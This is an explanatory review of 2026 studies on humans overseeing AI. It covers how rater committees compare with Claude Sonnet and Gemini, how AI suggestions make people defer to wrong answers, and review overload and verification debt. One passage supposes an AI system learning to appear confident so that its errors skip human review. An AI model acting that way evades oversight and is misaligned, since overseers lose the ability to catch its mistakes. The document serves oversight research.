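Most of the gain disappeared on a wider range of tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used questions about science, facts, long texts and deception. GPT-5-mini got 68.9 percent right, human majorities got 49.9 percent, and the best simple combination of the two got 69.3 percent. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 percent of the questions, so even picking the right answer whenever either had it would have reached only about 78 percent.

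Xu and colleagues also tested AI help on the items where the AI was least confident. When people saw the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, their accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent. The AI alone scored 37.7 percent, a difference of only about one question, since there were fewer than 200 items. The help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on items the AI got right. The 5.3-point gain on items it got wrong could easily be chance.

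In another method, the AI split each question into parts and asked people about the parts it was unsure of. This raised accuracy by 10 to 25 points on some factual and reading tasks, but did not raise it on any of the three sets of questions about deception. For those questions, the parts covered what a conversation was about but not whether the AI system in it was behaving suspiciously, so people could answer every part correctly without answering the original question.

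### The largest comparison so far

In October 2026, Shi, Christ and colleagues, a team that included several of the same researchers, published *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, a study of tasks closer to AI safety work. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. In one task, raters decide whether an AI assistant's last message is deceptive. In another, they decide whether a household robot should carry out an instruction or refuse it as dangerous. Other items test cultural knowledge, reasoning, or which of two replies a user preferred.

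Three people judged each item without help, and three more judged it with each of two forms of help. The most common answer in each group of three counted as the human verdict. Without help, that verdict was right 62.5 percent of the time, compared with 65.3 percent for Sonnet, a model from Anthropic. The scores are close partly because the researchers left out tasks on which a test model scored 70 percent or more, where people could have added little. The scores therefore don't show that people and AI are about equally good at oversight in general.

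People and Sonnet often failed on different items.

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Someone who always knew which answer to trust would have been right in 78.0 percent of cases, almost 13 percentage points more than Sonnet alone. In the other 22 percent, both answers were wrong.

A second AI model would have been less useful than the people. On the held-out items, pairing Sonnet with Google's Gemini and always choosing the better of their two answers would have given 74.9 percent accuracy. Pairing either model with people in the same way would have given 78 to 79 percent. The two models' errors were more correlated with each other (0.60) than people's errors were with a model's (0.41). A judge who is less accurate than a second AI can therefore still be a better check on the first, provided that the judge makes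 different errors.

Some of these differences came from greater caution rather than better judgment. On one group of household tasks, people rightly refused 48 dangerous instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet rightly refused only two that people accepted. But people also refused 15 harmless instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only one that people accepted. In a set of reports about insider trading, people were more trusting than Sonnet. Sonnet wrongly flagged 31 honest reports as deceptive that people did not, but it also caught four deceptive reports that people missed.

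### Help that makes people agree with the AI

In the first form of help, Sonnet suggested up to three answers to each question, with a short reason for each. Raters saw them in random order, without Sonnet's ranking or confidence. Overall, this help seemed to make almost no difference to the committees' accuracy, which went from 62.5 to 61.7 percent. The result looks different when the items are divided by whether Sonnet was right. The figures in the first row follow from the others.

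| Items | Share of all items | Committees without help | Committees with suggested answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right | 65.3% | about 76% | about 84% |
| Sonnet wrong | 34.7% | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| All | 100% | 62.5% | 61.7% |

With AI help, people did better on items Sonnet got right and much worse on items it got wrong. Sonnet got nearly twice as many items right as wrong, so a moderate gain on the first group almost cancels a large loss on the second. Overall accuracy therefore cannot show whether people still catch the AI's errors. A rater who copied all of Sonnet's answers would correct none of its errors but still score 65.3 percent, which is higher than 62.5 percent.

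The second form of help came from Gemini, which split each item into smaller questions and answered those it was confident about. With this help, the committees' overall accuracy, the usual measure, rose to 64.5 percent, but their accuracy on items that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2 to 21.8 percent. As a result, the best possible score for someone who always knew whether to trust the committee or Gemini fell from 76.6 to about 71 percent, calculated from the table.

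Shi and colleagues looked at cases where Sonnet's top choice was wrong but another answer on the list was right. Among raters who picked an answer from the list, only 11 percent picked the right one on the deception task, and 16 percent on the task about users' preferences. Raters could not see which answer was Sonnet's top choice, so its reasons for the wrong answer were probably more convincing than its reasons for the right one. With Gemini's method, Gemini had already filled in 96 percent of the smaller questions, so the people who answered questions about culture had little left to do except review.

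In one example, a user asked whether music could have harmful effects, and raters had to guess which of two replies the user had preferred. The replies made the same four points, but one ended by asking about a film the user had watched. All three unaided raters correctly chose that reply. Two AI systems, Sonnet and Gemini, confidently criticised the mention of the film as irrelevant, and all six raters who had seen their advice chose the other reply. The criticism sounded sensible, but the film may have come up earlier in the conversation, which none of the raters could see.

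### How much the comparison can show

The comparison between people with and without AI help is observational. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026, and it is unclear from their records whether people were assigned to them at random, so the people who received help may have differed from those who did not. But a group of weaker raters would probably have done worse on all kinds of item. The raters with help did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong, as we would expect if they had deferred to it.

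The size of the effect is uncertain for two other reasons. Sonnet provided one kind of help and Gemini the other, so the results don't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the model. The researchers also sorted the items by answers the models gave separately, not by the advice raters saw. Those answers could differ from the advice, especially on factual questions, because the models could search the web when answering on their own but not when helping people. On one set of factual questions, the committees that saw Sonnet's suggestions scored 26.3 points lower than those without help.

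The effect also varied by task. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when it is right to treat groups of people differently. On detailed plans for dangerous household tasks, accuracy fell from 89.7 percent to 81.2 percent with Sonnet's help and 84.9 percent with Gemini's. Accuracy on safe plans rose, so an average over all the plans would hide that people missed more of the dangerous ones.

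The researchers also describe two mistakes that had distorted their earlier results. On one set of questions, they had about seven unaided judgements per item but only about three with help. Votes that combine more judgements are more accurate, so the help looked harmful when it was not. On another set, their software had discarded a quarter of the unaided answers because people had typed them in an unexpected format, which made Gemini's help look much better than it was. They corrected both mistakes before publishing. Similar mistakes could easily go unnoticed in smaller studies, and the distortions they cause are larger than many of the effects researchers are trying to measure.

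The study also gives some evidence on whether judges mainly need more time. In some conditions, people spent much longer on the items, but their accuracy did not consistently improve. This does not settle the question, because the study did not set these times in advance, and people may have spent longer because the method of help was slow or the item was hard.

### Knowing whom to trust

Raising accuracy from 65.3 towards 78.0 percent requires knowing which of two conflicting verdicts is right. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings of people with models. Even with the best rule for choosing between verdicts in each combination, the results were on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the better of the two judges. Across all test items, the best rule for unaided people and Sonnet raised accuracy from 67.0 to 68.0 percent, while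 choosing correctly whenever they disagreed would have raised it to 79.1 percent.

The usual rule is to trust whoever is more confident, which works only if confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If you pick one of Sonnet's right answers and one of its wrong answers at random, there is a 73 percent chance that Sonnet was more confident of the right one. The figure is 68 percent for Gemini and 64 percent for agreement among the three people. All three are above the 50 percent expected by chance, but these signals are too weak to pick out most of the errors.

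The rules worked worst where people's corrections were most valuable. On tasks about deception and dangerous actions, three different rules all missed the same 59 percent or so of the available human corrections, compared with only 3 or 4 percent on the other tasks. In 39 cases, people rightly called a household task dangerous, but Sonnet accepted it in all five attempts, so the rule kept Sonnet's verdict.

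Google DeepMind's method raised accuracy because people did better than the AI rater on the sentences where its confidence was low. The rater was wrong on about 40 percent of those sentences and about 8 percent of the rest. But the high-confidence sentences were far more numerous and contained more than half of the rater's errors, and the method never sent them to a person. If a system had learned to appear confident, people would see even fewer of its errors. An organisation that has people check only the cases an AI system flags is relying on the system to flag its own errors. To find the errors it doesn't flag, the organisation would also have to give people a random sample of the high-confidence cases.

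Shi and colleagues suggest showing people evidence without a verdict, as Jain's team did, or asking people for their own judgement before they see any advice. Either approach would preserve more of the disagreement that makes a second judge useful. But evidence chosen by an AI system can also mislead, since the system might leave out a source that contradicts it.

### When review becomes a routine

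In most of these experiments, people spent about an hour judging. Someone who supervises an AI system at work may do it all day, and the system is usually right. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on people in this position. AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, often ask their users for permission to continue, and users who have to approve one request after another stop paying close attention to them. Users are also more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before making their own.

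Experienced programmers also take shortcuts. Some treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, or assume code is correct because it passes its tests. These habits save time and usually do no harm, so people have little reason to drop them until something goes wrong.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising AI also makes people worse at supervising it. People who hand over a task get less practice at it, and beginners may never learn it well enough to notice a mistake. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation, in which the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare times it fails. The evidence for AI agents is still early, and much of it relies on self-reports or covers only short-term effects. One-hour experiments cannot test whether the same person judges worse after a year than on the first day.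 If developers also train systems on what users approve, careless approvals could teach those systems the wrong behavior.

Most of the proposed remedies are old ones from other automated work. Employers can rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and have them keep doing some of the work by hand. Developers can make an agent pause for real questions at important points instead of asking for constant approval. All of these take time, which companies hope to save by using agents.

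### More outputs and rarer errors

Even attentive reviewers can have too much to review. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, considers patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone can submit work and AI makes submissions cheap to write. If V is the number of submissions in a given period, L the hours needed to review one properly and C the hours that reviewers have, proper review requires

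V × L ≤ C

When reviewing every submission in full would take more time than reviewers have, they must skip some submissions or spend less time on each. For example, when a promotion leaves patent examiners fewer hours per application, they search less for prior art and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

Hiring more reviewers helps only for a while if the work keeps growing by a fixed percentage. If V × L grows by 30 percent a year, doubling the number of reviewers offsets 2.6 years of growth. Naito therefore wants to limit how much each person can submit. The paper is theoretical, and nobody has measured these quantities well enough to predict when a particular institution will be overwhelmed.

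More accurate AI may not solve the problem. In an example from the paper, AI triples the number of applications an agency receives and better screening halves the agency's error rate, but harmful approvals still rise by half. If the agency used to receive 1,000 applications a year and wrongly approved 2 percent, it made 20 harmful approvals. Now it receives 3,000 and wrongly approves 1 percent, so it makes 30.

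The calculation assumes that the additional applications are as risky as the old ones, and it leaves out their benefits. The agency will probably also approve many more useful products, and people might reasonably accept ten extra harmful ones in exchange. That trade is harder to accept when a single failure could be catastrophic or irreversible, and the number of failures then matters more than the error rate.

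Reviewers also tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Naito cites older research that found this pattern among inspectors looking for faults. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 outputs contain an error and a reviewer catches 80 percent of them, so 20 get through. A better system makes only 10 errors per 1,000 outputs, but the reviewer becomes less watchful and catches half of them, so five get through, which is still fewer than before. But if people use the better system for 5,000 outputs instead of 1,000, 25 errors get through, more than the original 20.

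Planting known errors among the outputs and counting how many reviewers find can help keep them alert. It also measures how well they are doing, which is otherwise unknown because the errors they miss leave no trace in the records. However, planted errors have to resemble real ones, and people can only plant the kinds they already recognise.

### Judges who had already done the work

Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, point out that an expert may need minutes to assess a claim that would take a novice days. They call the checking that people postpone "verification debt". It builds up when researchers base their next step on an AI system's unchecked claim. A mistake in that claim then becomes harder to find and affects more of the work. Celik and Al-Hashimi propose recording which claims depend on which others, and stopping at important decisions until someone has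 checked the claims involved or openly accepted the risk.

In *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026), AI agents worked on research questions from two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors judged the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. These judges had an unusually large advantage because, unlike the raters in the other experiments, they had already worked on the questions. They could compare an agent's choices with their own and did not have to rely on how convincing the report sounded.

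Two cases cannot show how often such judges are right, and researchers may judge an approach too harshly when it differs from their own. But the contrast suggests that doing the work first protects people from deferring to an AI system, much as forming an opinion before seeing advice does. This protection also takes more time than any other available, because it covers only questions that people have already worked on.
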